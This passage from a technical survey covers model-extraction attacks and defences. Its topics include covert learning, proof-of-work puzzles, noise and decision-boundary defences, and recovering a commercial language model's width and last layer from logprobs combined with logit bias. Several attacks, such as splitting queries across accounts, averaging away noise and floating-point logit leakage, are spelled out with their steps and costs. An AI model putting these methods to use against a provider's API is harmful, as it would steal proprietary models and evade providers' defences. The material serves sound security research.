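Karchmer's main result covers any model that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. Under the subexponential LPN assumption, no efficient observational defence for such a model can be sound and also satisfy a basic form of completeness.

A complete defence must serve honest clients, including those whose inputs are random. A covert attacker's queries look random to every efficient observer. A defence that served the honest clients but blocked or misled the covert attacker would be telling the two apart, and the provider could use it to solve LPN. So the defence must also serve the attacker, who gets a good copy of the model.

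The attacker needs to know nothing about the defence and can choose all the queries before seeing any answers. A better detector would not help unless it had far more computing power than any realistic provider has. The result therefore also applies to detectors that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment could show.

Splitting queries between accounts can hide them even without any assumption about LPN. In the attack on the secret string, the two strings in each pair differ in one bit, but each is perfectly random on its own. If an attacker sends one from each of two accounts, each account's record contains only random strings, so a provider that examines the accounts separately cannot detect the attack, however powerful its computers. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) extends this idea to any fixed number of servers. If k servers share the queries, even k − 1 of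 them working together learn no more than they would from random examples. With accounts in place of servers, the provider would need to link all k accounts to detect the attack.

### Where the theorem does not apply

A neural network can compute a decision tree, so no efficient observational defence can protect every network. But a classifier trained on photographs may be nothing like a small decision tree, and Karchmer's theorem does not settle whether a monitor could protect it. Some networks need no defence, such as those mentioned earlier that encode a cryptographic function and that nobody can copy efficiently.

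Canetti and Karchmer's masked queries look like random strings of 0s and 1s. As images, they would look like television static, and a provider that expects photographs would notice them at once. Karchmer extended the method to other input distributions, but only when the features are independent of one another and the function depends on very few of them. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, so this extension does not cover image classifiers.

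Attackers of image classifiers, however, may not need to mask their queries. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) notes that Covert Learning only makes sense where learning from random examples is computationally hard. If random examples are enough, an attacker can send the same queries as an honest customer, and a complete defence has to answer them. The experiments in which suitable photographs and their labels gave copies of about 90% accuracy suggest that random examples are enough for many image classifiers.

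The theorem also does not cover a provider that alters every answer, as the reverse sigmoid, MAD and ModelGuard do, because such a provider does not need to tell attackers from customers. But honest customers receive the altered answers too, so the protection again depends on how much distortion they will accept.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) separately shows that if the provider of a two-class model returns the wrong label at random with a fixed probability, an attacker needs only a logarithmic factor more queries than if every label were correct. The attacker can repeat each input and take the majority answer, as long as the errors are drawn independently for each query.

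Canetti and Karchmer also consider an observer that tampers with answers. The learner starts with some examples whose true answers it knows, and mixes test queries based on these with masked learning queries. The observer cannot tell the two kinds apart, so if it changes answers often enough to spoil the learning, it will also change answers to the tests, and the learner will notice and stop. A provider therefore cannot selectively mislead such an attacker unnoticed. But an attacker who stops has no copy, so a provider willing to distort everybody's answers could still prevent copying in this setting.

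### Charging computation for each answer

A provider can also leave every answer intact and make suspicious users do extra computation before they receive it. Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, adapt the puzzle that Bitcoin miners solve. The provider sends the user a string, and the user must find an ending for it such that the hash of the whole (a fixed-length scrambled summary) starts with k zero bits. The user can only do this by trying endings one after another, which takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero bit doubles the work. The provider can check the solution with a single calculation.

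To set the puzzle's difficulty, the provider trains many separate models on parts of its data, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 250 for two simpler datasets. These models vote on each query. If they agree, the answer reveals little about the training data, and if they disagree, it reveals more. The provider adds up how much each user's answers have revealed and compares this total with the total expected from an honest user after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference between the two totals.

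The table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy. The times cover all the queries together.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user, suitable images | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker, suitable images | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Attacker, unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 24 hours | 87.8% |
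| Attacker, artificial images | 20 million | 89 hours | 34 days | 87.2% |

The first row shows the accuracy an honest user would get by training an ordinary copy on their own queries. Honest users waited 23% longer on CIFAR-10, 14% longer on MNIST and 3% longer on a dataset of house numbers, all well under the doubling that the researchers had allowed for. The attacker with unrelated photographs waited about 170 times longer. But that attacker still got the same copy, and the extra 24 hours were on only one machine, which is cheap to rent.

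The attacker with suitable images did no more puzzle work per query than an honest user and made the best copy of all, using semi-supervised learning on the 8,000 labelled images and as many unlabelled ones. Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the puzzles. Choosing the queries that seemed to need the least work reduced the attacker's work but usually made the copy worse. Suitable images differed too little in the work they required for an attacker to gain much by choosing among them.

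Opening new accounts is a more serious threat, because the puzzles get harder as one user's total grows. The researchers suggest basing each puzzle's difficulty only on the query it accompanies, so that an attacker could not get easier puzzles by spreading queries across accounts, but they leave building and testing this to future work.

For honest users with rare inputs, this defence is much milder than adaptive misinformation. The voting models will probably disagree about an unusual photograph, so its owner may face a harder puzzle but will still get the right answer. Users with slower computers also take longer to solve the same puzzle. The researchers suggest having the user's processor prove that it has waited instead, which would save energy but requires special hardware.

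Karchmer's attacker would avoid the harder puzzles. The provider calculates the difficulty from the queries and its models' votes, and in the theorem's setting no efficient calculation can distinguish a covert attacker's queries from random ones, even with extra information about the model. Each query would therefore take about as much computation as an honest user's. The attacker would still have to do this work for every query, which a defence that only tries to spot attackers does not require, but the provider can increase this basic amount of work only by increasing it for its customers too. A covert attack on an image classifier would face the harder puzzles, because its queries would not look like photographs.

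## Adding noise that cannot be averaged away

A provider who cannot tell attackers from customers can still add random noise to every answer, which Karchmer's theorem does not rule out. However, the random errors cancel out when an attacker combines many answers, which most customers do not do.

### Why independent noise is a poor trade

Suppose an API forecasts house prices with a linear model that has 11 parameters, one for each of ten inputs plus a constant. The provider adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $10,000 to each forecast, so the forecast a customer gets is typically off by $10,000.

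An attacker who sends the same query k times and averages the answers divides the noise by √k, so 100 repeats reduce it to $1,000. Repeating 11 suitable queries 100 times each takes 1,100 queries, and the attacker can then solve the 11 equations as before. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes this attack. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020), the attacker starts with two repeats, computes a 95% confidence interval for the true answer, and doubles the number of repeats until the interval is narrow enough. For an accuracy of ±$1,000, this attacker would stop at 512 repeats.

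The attacker can reduce the effect of the noise without repeating a query. Fitting a model with d parameters to n noisy answers by least squares gives an average squared error of dσ²/n on the queried inputs, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 1,100 different houses, that is 1% of σ², or a typical error of $1,000 again. With 110,000 houses, the typical error falls to $100, while the customer's error is still $10,000.

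### Fixing the noise to the input

The provider can store each noisy answer, or compute the noise from the input, so that the same query always gets the same reply and repeating it is useless. This does nothing against an attacker who fits a model to different inputs, because the errors on those inputs are still independent. The attacker can also query houses that differ by a tenth of a square metre and average the replies, since the true forecasts are almost equal but the noise is different each time.

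Neighbouring inputs would have to share their noise to prevent this. In the extreme case, the provider adds the same $10,000 to every forecast:

| Noise | Customer's typical error | Copy from 11 queries, 100 times each | Copy from 1,100 different queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for every answer | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Fixed for each input | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| The same for all inputs | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

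If every forecast has the same error, the copy is exactly as wrong as the forecasts customers receive. But an attacker who knows some actual sale prices could notice that the forecasts are too high on average and subtract the difference.

Random label changes have the same weakness. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* concludes that the chance of a wrong label has to depend on the query and on the model. Even that may not be enough, because Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) show in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* that an attacker with enough queries can recover a two-class model exactly if the chance stays below one half for every input. The correct label is then still the more common one for every input, so the original model matches the returned labels more often than any other model does.

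### Comparing the cost of copying with the cost of collecting data

Wang and colleagues, whose *Model Privacy* framework supplied the ratio PL_n/U_n at the start of this reference, judge attacks and defences by what they cost. An attacker could train a model on data collected from the world instead of on the provider's answers. For a given target error, the strength of an attack is

(observations needed from the world × cost of each) / (queries needed × cost of each),

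taken in the limit as the target error shrinks to zero. The strength of a defence is the inverse of this ratio. Wang and colleagues call an attack or a defence "potent" if its strength is infinite.

Real sale prices vary for reasons that no model captures, so an attacker who trains on them needs a number of observations proportional to 1/e to reach a squared error of e. With an undefended API, the attacker can recover the linear model exactly from 11 queries. If the provider adds independent noise as large as the natural variation, the attacker needs as many queries as they would have needed sale prices. Copying is then worthwhile only if a query costs less than collecting a sale price.

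### A theorem for nearest-neighbour copies

The framework's theorems measure both the copy's error, PL_n, and the error in customers' answers, U_n, as squared errors. One theorem covers attackers who use k-nearest neighbours, a method that predicts the answer for an input by averaging the answers to the k closest queries. It makes these assumptions:

- The model has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its answer never changes by more than the distance between two inputs (it is Lipschitz).
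- Customers and attackers send independent queries from the same distribution, which covers the whole input space.
- The attacker may choose any k.
- U_n does not shrink as fast as n^(−2/d).

The table gives the rates, with an example for two inputs and U = 0.01, which means a customer's answers are typically off by 0.1. The rates leave out constant factors, so the numbers show only orders of magnitude.

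| Defence | Copy's squared error | After 10,000 queries | After 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | at most n^(−2/d) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Independent noise | (U/n)^(2/(d+2)) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| The same noise on every answer | U | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The theorem also shows that no defence can push the copy's error above the order of U. A provider can therefore make these attackers' copies about as bad as the service, but not much worse.

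Noise can also be partly shared between answers. Wang and colleagues analyse noise whose correlation between the i-th and j-th answers falls off as |i − j|^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1. This adds a term σ²n^(−γ) to the copy's error, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of queries. With γ = 0.2, this term is still about a sixth of the noise variance after 10,000 queries.

### Noise aimed at the attacker's method

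Wang and colleagues get a ratio above 1 by designing the noise for a particular learning method. In their example, the model is a polynomial in one variable. The attacker fits polynomials of many degrees and chooses one using a statistical criterion that weighs a closer fit against a higher degree.

The defence, Order Disguise, looks at all the queries together and adds errors that follow a polynomial of a higher degree k. The attacker's criterion then selects degree k, and the copy makes large errors on new inputs. The theorem shows that PL_n is at least of order k^γ · U_n, where γ here depends on how the queries are distributed. For normally distributed queries, γ can be 2 and k can be 4 ln n, so the guaranteed ratio of PL_n to U_n grows as (ln n)². Going from 100 queries to 10,000 quadruples it. The result requires that the attacker consider high enough degrees and that U_n be large enough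 to make the criterion select degree k.

An attacker can get around this defence by changing method. If the true model is quadratic and the attacker always fits a quadratic, the copy's average squared error on the queried inputs is at most U, because least squares cannot increase the added errors. Where the assumptions of the nearest-neighbour theorem hold, a nearest-neighbour attacker also gets an error of at most the order of U. The defence also requires the provider to see a whole batch of queries before answering any of them, which most APIs do not allow.

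In a simulation with a quadratic model and 20 to 500 queries, 20 queries were enough to copy the undefended model perfectly, and independent noise made little difference. Order Disguise was the only defence that made the copy worse than the service. But the service was already very bad, since with U = 0.25 customers' answers were typically off by 0.5 when the true answers lie between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues also tested a hate-speech detector trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Without a defence, an attacker could train a copy with 85% accuracy using 1,000 queries. At an assumed price of one cent per query or human label, the queries for the copy would cost $10, while labelling the original's training data would cost over $1,000. Randomly shuffling the scores hardly hindered the attacker, nor did the reverse sigmoid, and adaptive misinformation had a limited effect.

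Their own defence, Misleading Shift, finds the most common class among the queries and raises its score in every answer. If the detector gives a comment a 0.60 chance of being toxic and most of the queries are normal, a shift of 1 on the logarithmic scale lowers the returned chance to 0.36. The copies learned to label almost everything normal, and their F1 score (a measure of how well a model finds the toxic comments) fell close to zero.

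However, the shift is fixed and reversible. An attacker who knows its size can undo it exactly, and one who doesn't has to estimate only one number, for which a few hand-labelled comments might be enough. The result therefore applies to attackers who train on the answers without correcting them. The shift also affects customers, because it makes the API label some toxic comments as normal.

### Random answers near the decision boundary

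*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) proposes a boundary differentially private layer, which adds noise only where attackers learn most. The layer protects two-class models that return labels. It adapts differential privacy, a standard way of adding noise to published results so that they reveal little about any one person's data.

For each query, the provider moves each input feature up and down by a distance Δ and checks whether the label changes. If any of these moves changes it, the query lies in the "boundary-sensitive zone", and the provider returns the wrong label with probability

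1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε).

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means more noise. With ε = 0.01, the setting in the main tests, a query inside the zone gets the wrong label 46.5% of the time. The provider stores the reply and returns it if the query is repeated. Queries outside the zone get the true label.

The proven guarantee is that someone who sees the replies to two queries in the zone can hardly tell whether their true labels are the same. With ε = 0.01, the odds that they are the same stay between 0.99 and 1.01. This does not support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker cannot locate the boundary within the zone however many queries they send, because the true label is still slightly more common than the wrong one, as in Xian and colleagues' result on label changes. By a simple calculation, a majority vote over about 540 different but neighbouring queries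 on the same side of the boundary gives the true label 95% of the time. Storing the replies does not prevent this, because the queries are all different.

In tests on mushroom and census data, the layer lowered the copy's agreement with the original by up to 12 percentage points. Agreement levelled off by 20,000 queries at the latest, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign of a permanent ceiling. But 20,000 queries are enough to determine the label by majority vote at only about 37 points. Li and colleagues report that agreement under their flooding attack on the mushroom data rose from 61% with 1,000 queries to 88% with 20,000. Repeating a query should not help an attacker if the layer stores its replies, so the improvement may come from a larger number of different queries, or from a version of the layer that doesn't store replies.

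Customers received the true label on more than 80% of queries in most tests. The wrong labels fall on borderline cases, where a customer most needs the model's help. For example, the mushroom model classifies mushrooms as poisonous or edible, and its reply for a borderline specimen is almost random.

The layer does less for image classifiers. Zheng, Ye and colleagues tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs in an extended version, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*. Agreement fell by 1.5 points when the attacker chose images at random, and by 4 and 2.7 points when the attacker sought images near the boundary. Customers still received the true label more than 90% of the time. Zheng and colleagues note that their method for finding the zone may be unreliable with thousands of input features.

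### The adversary-benignity curve

Xian and colleagues compare such results on a graph called the adversary-benignity curve. The horizontal axis shows how often customers get the original model's label, and the vertical axis shows how often the copy agrees with the original. On the 45-degree line, the copy matches the original as often as the service's answers do, so a provider wants points below it.

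They show that one defence puts the attacker on this line. The provider picks a zone and answers every query in it by coin toss. Suppose the zone receives 20% of queries, so customers get a wrong label 10% of the time. The attacker looks for the model that disagrees least often with the replies. The original fits the replies no better than a model that gives the opposite label throughout the zone and the same label elsewhere. An attacker who picks one of the two at random gets a copy that is wrong on either 0% or 20% of queries, which averages 10%.

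This requires a twin among the models the provider could have used, one that gives the opposite labels near the boundary and the same labels further out. Logistic regression has no such twin, because a single flat boundary cannot reverse the labels near it without also reversing them further out. The attacker could find the band of random replies and draw the boundary through its middle. The boundary layer also returns each label with equal probability only when ε is zero.

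On the curve, the results of Zheng and colleagues start well below the line, at about 90% for customers and 62% for the copy after 1,000 queries. By 20,000 queries, both figures approach 80%.

Xian and colleagues also write the contest as a single optimisation problem:

min over queries X, max over defences g, min over copies f, of the copy's expected error.

The attacker chooses the queries, the provider chooses the defence that harms the attacker most given those queries, and the attacker then fits the best copy. Xian and colleagues' algorithm makes the provider choose from a fixed list of defences. They prove only that it approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which need not be the best solution. In almost all the results for a model that tells the digits 2 and 8 apart, the copy was better than the service. They expected this, since the attacker can plan the queries around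 the possible defences.

### How much the proofs raise the attacker's cost

The broadest proven increase comes from plain independent noise. Wang and colleagues prove rates for models that satisfy a smoothness condition called Hölder continuity, which includes the Lipschitz models above. The rates hold for any learning method and any choice of queries. To reach a squared error e, an attacker needs on the order of e^(−d/2α) queries without a defence, where α measures smoothness, and σ² · e^(−1−d/2α) with noise of variance σ². Dividing the second by the first shows that noise multiplies the number of queries by

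σ² / e,

the customers' squared error divided by the copy's, again up to a constant factor.

An attacker who accepts a copy as inaccurate as the service therefore needs about as many queries as before, while one who wants a tenth of the customers' typical error needs about 100 times as many. The increase is the same in the house-price example, from 11 queries to 1,100. These rates are for the hardest models in the class, so an attacker may need far fewer queries to copy an ordinary one.

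The other defences give these guarantees, which concern the finished copy, unlike ModelGuard's entropy bound on recovered scores:

| Model | Attacker | Noise | Proven effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz function | Nearest neighbours | The same on every answer | Copy's error stays at the order of the customers' error, however many queries |
| Polynomial in one variable | Polynomial regression that chooses its own degree | Order Disguise | Copy's error exceeds the customers' by a growing factor, at least (ln n)² for normally distributed queries |
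| Two-class model with a twin | Minimises disagreement with the replies | Coin toss inside a zone | Copy's average error equals the customers' |
| Two-class model | Minimises disagreement with the replies | Wrong labels with probability below one half | None in the long run, since the attacker recovers the model |

Wang and colleagues also give guarantees for defences against attackers who use kernel regression and neural networks. These defences too are tailored to the attacker's method, which a provider serving the public would have to guess.

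## Recovering a language model's last layer from its logits

At each step, a language model gives a raw score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary, often around 100,000 of them. In March 2024, two teams independently showed that someone who collects enough of these scores can work out the size of the model's internal layers and most of the information in its last layer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tests this on commercial models and assesses defences. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) focuses more on what customers can learn about the models they pay for.

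### Why the logits reveal the width

Everything before the last layer turns the prompt into a hidden state, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix W with one row of h weights for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the hidden state gives the l logits.

Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so all possible lists lie in a space of at most h dimensions. Suppose the attacker collects the logits for n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the n hidden states, and the rank of Q (the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others) is at most h. As the attacker adds prompts, the rank rises until it reaches h and then stops, as long as W and the hidden states use all h dimensions.

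The table shows a toy model with a width of 2 and five tokens. The hidden states for the three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3).

| Token | Weights in W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The attacker sees only the last three columns. The third is twice the first minus the second, and any further prompt would also give a linear combination of the first two. The columns therefore have rank 2, so the model's width is 2.

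The first two columns also form a copy of the last layer, W̃ = W·G, where the columns of G are the hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker cannot find G from the logits, because a model with last layer W̃ and hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) would return the same table. Carlini and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains for transformers, the standard design of language models. An attacker can recover a logistic regression exactly, because they choose its inputs. Here, the inputs to the last layer are hidden states, which the attacker never sees.

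G accounts for 4 of the 10 numbers in the toy layer but a much smaller share of a real one. With a width of 4,096 and 100,000 tokens, the layer has about 410 million weights and G has about 17 million.

In practice, because of rounding errors, no column is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker instead uses singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into separate directions and measures the size of each, and estimates the width h by counting the directions before the sizes drop sharply. This gave the width to within 1 for five of six open models with up to 65 billion parameters. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary precision the model's hidden states use only 757 directions. After correction for G, the typical error in the recovered weights was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

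### Getting logits from an API that hides them

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. Some returned the logarithms of the probabilities, called logprobs, for the five most likely tokens. OpenAI also offered a "logit bias" setting that let users add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens.

An attacker can use these two options together to recover every logit. In the toy model's first prompt, E is the top token with a logit of 5. The attacker adds 10 to A's logit, raising it from 1 to 11, and reads the logprobs of A and E. Turning logits into logprobs subtracts the same amount from every token's logit, so the difference between A and E is still 6. Subtracting the bias of 10 gives −4, the true difference between their logits. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had described a similar method that reads the top two probabilities.

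With five logprobs per answer, each query reveals four new logits, so a full list for 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. Finding only the width takes fewer, because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens. The attacker learns only the differences between logits, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The attack still works, but it leaves one row of h numbers, shared by all tokens, undetermined.

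### What the attacks recovered

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
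| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To protect the weights, the researchers extracted the last layer only for ada and babbage, not the other three models. Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 had the same weakness, but the researchers had no permission to attack them.

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would raise the apparent width. They also guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, the usual number at that width. That guess is much less well supported than a measured width, because the rank doesn't depend on how many layers a model has.

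Neither team recovered anything before the last layer, because the method depends on that layer being a plain matrix multiplication and the earlier steps are more complicated. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a blog post by Carlini and colleagues with the same title as their paper, says that directly extending the method to the whole model is probably impossible. A competitor gains little from the last layer alone, and would do better to copy the model's abilities from the text it generates.

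The competitor might gain more from the logits themselves. Once the attacker knows the space the logits lie in, a few of them determine the rest. In the toy model, a new prompt with −1 for A and 3 for B must give 2, −5 and 10 for the other tokens. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of queries needed for a full output from about 20,000 to 800. The attacker can then recover all 100,000 scores from an API that shows five at a time, and full scores are better training material than the chosen token alone.

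### Keeping logprobs and logit bias apart

The researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. According to the blog post, both companies limited users' ability to combine logit bias with logprobs. In OpenAI's API, logit bias no longer affected the logprobs that users saw.

The attacker can still see which token the model chooses. With randomness set to zero, the API always returns the top token, so the attacker can search for the bias at which another token replaces it. In the toy model's first prompt, A replaces E once A's bias passes 4. Carlini and colleagues adjusted the biases of many tokens at once and needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when they could read logprobs. Overall, they estimate that the attack becomes about ten times as expensive. At that rate, recovering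 the last layers of the two GPT-3.5 models would cost about $20,000 and $80,000.

They also prove that an attacker who sees only tokens cannot do much better. If each query can bias 300 tokens, the answer is one of about 300 tokens and so carries at most 8.2 bits of information. At the precision they reached, a logit contains about 25 bits, so recovering one takes at least 3 queries. The proof assumes that logits are independent and evenly spread, so it no longer applies once the attacker knows the space the logits lie in and can work out most of them from the others.

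Most customers lose nothing from this separation. They can still read the logprob of the chosen token to see how confident the model was in its answer. *ODAR* (2026), for example, measures uncertainty from that token alone, so cutting the list off after five tokens does not affect it. The separation does hurt customers who evaluate a model by comparing fixed answers. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) adds up the logprobs of the tokens in each candidate label and picks the label with the highest total. If a label's first token is not in the API's list, the customer can no longer use the bias to add it and read its logprob.

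### Removing one of the options

Removing logprobs altogether would be a worse tradeoff than separation. The attacker would face the same search, but customers could no longer check the model's calibration or use probabilities to evaluate it.

Removing logit bias stops the attack. Anthropic had never offered it, so its models were not vulnerable, according to the blog post. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias, though Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak logits. Removing it hurts customers who use it to control the text, for instance to allow only the answers "yes" and "no". *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) also uses it to adapt a model to a new task, by learning a fixed bias for each token.

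Carlini and colleagues suggest letting customers ban tokens instead of biasing them. Customers would keep some control over the output, but an API that also returned logprobs would need to keep the list of banned tokens short. Otherwise an attacker could repeatedly ban the tokens just below the top one and read the logits of the next few.

A provider could instead limit the number of bias queries per prompt, so that nobody collects h logits for any prompt. This would not affect customers who use one bias setting on many prompts. But the provider would have to keep a record of everyone's queries and recognise when one attacker is using several accounts. A limit tied to the true width would also reveal the width.

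### Rounding the scores and adding noise

Rounding logprobs to four decimals would barely affect the main attack. The attacker subtracts two logprobs, so the rounding error in a logit difference is at most 0.0001. Rounding would do more against another attack in the same paper, which works when the API returns only the top logprob and allows only a bias of −1. Applying that bias to a token with probability p raises the top token's logprob by about 0.63p, and rounding to four decimals hides that change for most tokens less likely than about 1 in 10,000. Customers would hardly notice the rounding.

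Storing the model itself at lower precision does not help either. Carlini and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, and the attack found the same width with the same number of queries.

Noise on the logits makes every column of Q slightly wrong, so none is an exact mixture of the others. In tests on GPT-2, ada and babbage, the error in the extracted layer grew with the noise. The noise was the same each time a prompt was repeated, so the attacker could not average it away that way. But if the noise differs between prompts, its effect shrinks as the attacker sends more prompts, as in the house-price example. The provider would need enough noise to hide the weakest of the h directions, and customers would notice it. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each logit typically shifts the odds between two tokens by about 15%.

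Carlini and colleagues propose a cleverer use of noise that hides only the width. The provider adds extra columns to W and multiplies them by random numbers, small enough not to change the answers much but large enough to look real. They made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

The provider could also remove the weakness by changing the model. Adding a second large layer after a nonlinear step would mean the logits were no longer confined to a small space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, that layer would need over 10 billion weights. Finlayson and colleagues suggest avoiding a large vocabulary, for example with models that read and write single bytes. Customers would keep every API option, but the provider would have to train a new model.

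### What customers could learn from the logits

Restricting logits also makes it harder for customers to check on the provider. Each model's logits lie in a distinct space, so a customer who has mapped that space can tell when the model changes. If the logits change but the space does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or part of the model. A new space suggests that the provider has retrained the whole model. The same test can show that a company is selling somebody else's open model under its own name. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommended that providers leave their API options unchanged.

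Libon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many providers had restricted logprobs because of the risk of extraction. But some APIs still return them. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) gave OpenAI's Completions and Chat Completions APIs as examples.

Even 20 logprobs from a single API call can reveal the number format of a model's logits, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. Logprobs are logits shifted by one shared constant, so they searched for a constant that turns all 20 back into numbers a given format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits also reveal details of the user's input that the user did not ask about.

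### Recovering more of the model

Two later lines of work narrow what the 2024 attacks left unknown about the last layer. The first narrows G, using the fact that most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. The hidden states therefore lie on a sphere, and the logits on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid reduces the unknown G to a rotation or reflection, which roughly halves the missing numbers. Finlayson and colleagues did this in 2025 for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. At a width of 4,096, the attacker would need about 8.4 million prompts instead of a few thousand, and the computation for fitting grows with the sixth power of the width. Finlayson and colleagues consider the attack infeasible for commercial models.

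The second recovers the missing row, the part that depends on the common shift of all the logits. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) does this using only the chosen tokens. This is possible only because computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between storable numbers double at every power of two. Logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as logits of 29.875 and 27.875, but if the attacker adds biases that bring each pair close to 32, rounding makes different tokens win. From such results, an attacker who knows a range for a pair of logits can recover them exactly in at most 52 queries.

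Chen and Gong used this to recover the last layer, apart from G, of a tiny model with 512 tokens and a width of 64. They needed about 14,300 token choices per prompt, and 72 prompts were enough to find the width. They also recovered exact logits from a 600-million-parameter model through three widely used serving programs, but on machines they controlled. The method would be harder to use on a busy commercial service because logits shift slightly when the number of requests processed together changes. The provider can also prevent the leak with very little extra computation by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. In tests, this left the chosen tokens unchanged.

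Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, reached weights deeper inside a model, but only by sending inputs directly to one internal block and reading its raw outputs, which no ordinary API allows. Their tests of rounding and noise are still relevant. Both defences substantially weakened the attack at its original settings, but when they spaced their queries differently to suit the perturbed outputs, the recovered weight directions matched the true ones almost as well as without any defence.

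## Poisoning the text a language model writes

A provider that hides its logits still has to send customers text, and text is enough to train a copy. The reasoning trace is the most useful part for an attacker, so several providers show customers only a summary of it. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to show the whole trace while making it less useful for training a copy. Their method makes the target more likely to pick tokens that would make a copy worse at a chosen task.

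### The sampling rule

At each step, the provider's software draws the next token x at random according to the model's probabilities p(x). A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature, the likeliest tokens win almost every time. Antidistillation sampling adds a second term to this rule:

new probability of x ∝ exp( log p(x) / τ + λ · Δ(x) ).

The sign ∝ means the provider rescales the results to sum to one. Δ(x) estimates how much training on x at this point would raise a copy's loss, its error on the task the provider wants to protect. λ sets the strength of the poisoning, and λ = 0 gives ordinary sampling.

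Suppose τ is 1, λ is 0.1, and only three tokens could come next. The table shows what the rule does when the target spreads its probability across the tokens and when it puts nearly all of it on one.

| Next token | Estimated harm Δ | Unsure: before | Unsure: after | Certain: before | Certain: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | −5 | 70% | 41% | 97% | 86% |
| "Then" | 0 | 25% | 24% | 2% | 3% |
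| "Hmm" | 20 | 5% | 35% | 1% | 11% |

The most harmful token becomes seven times as likely in the first case, but in the second the target still chooses a different token most of the time. The rule therefore has most of its effect where the target has several reasonable ways to continue the text, and an attacker can exploit this.

### Estimating the harm for every token at once

The provider estimates the harm on a proxy model. Taken literally, the estimate is

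Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η · ∇log p(x; θ)) − ℓ(θ),

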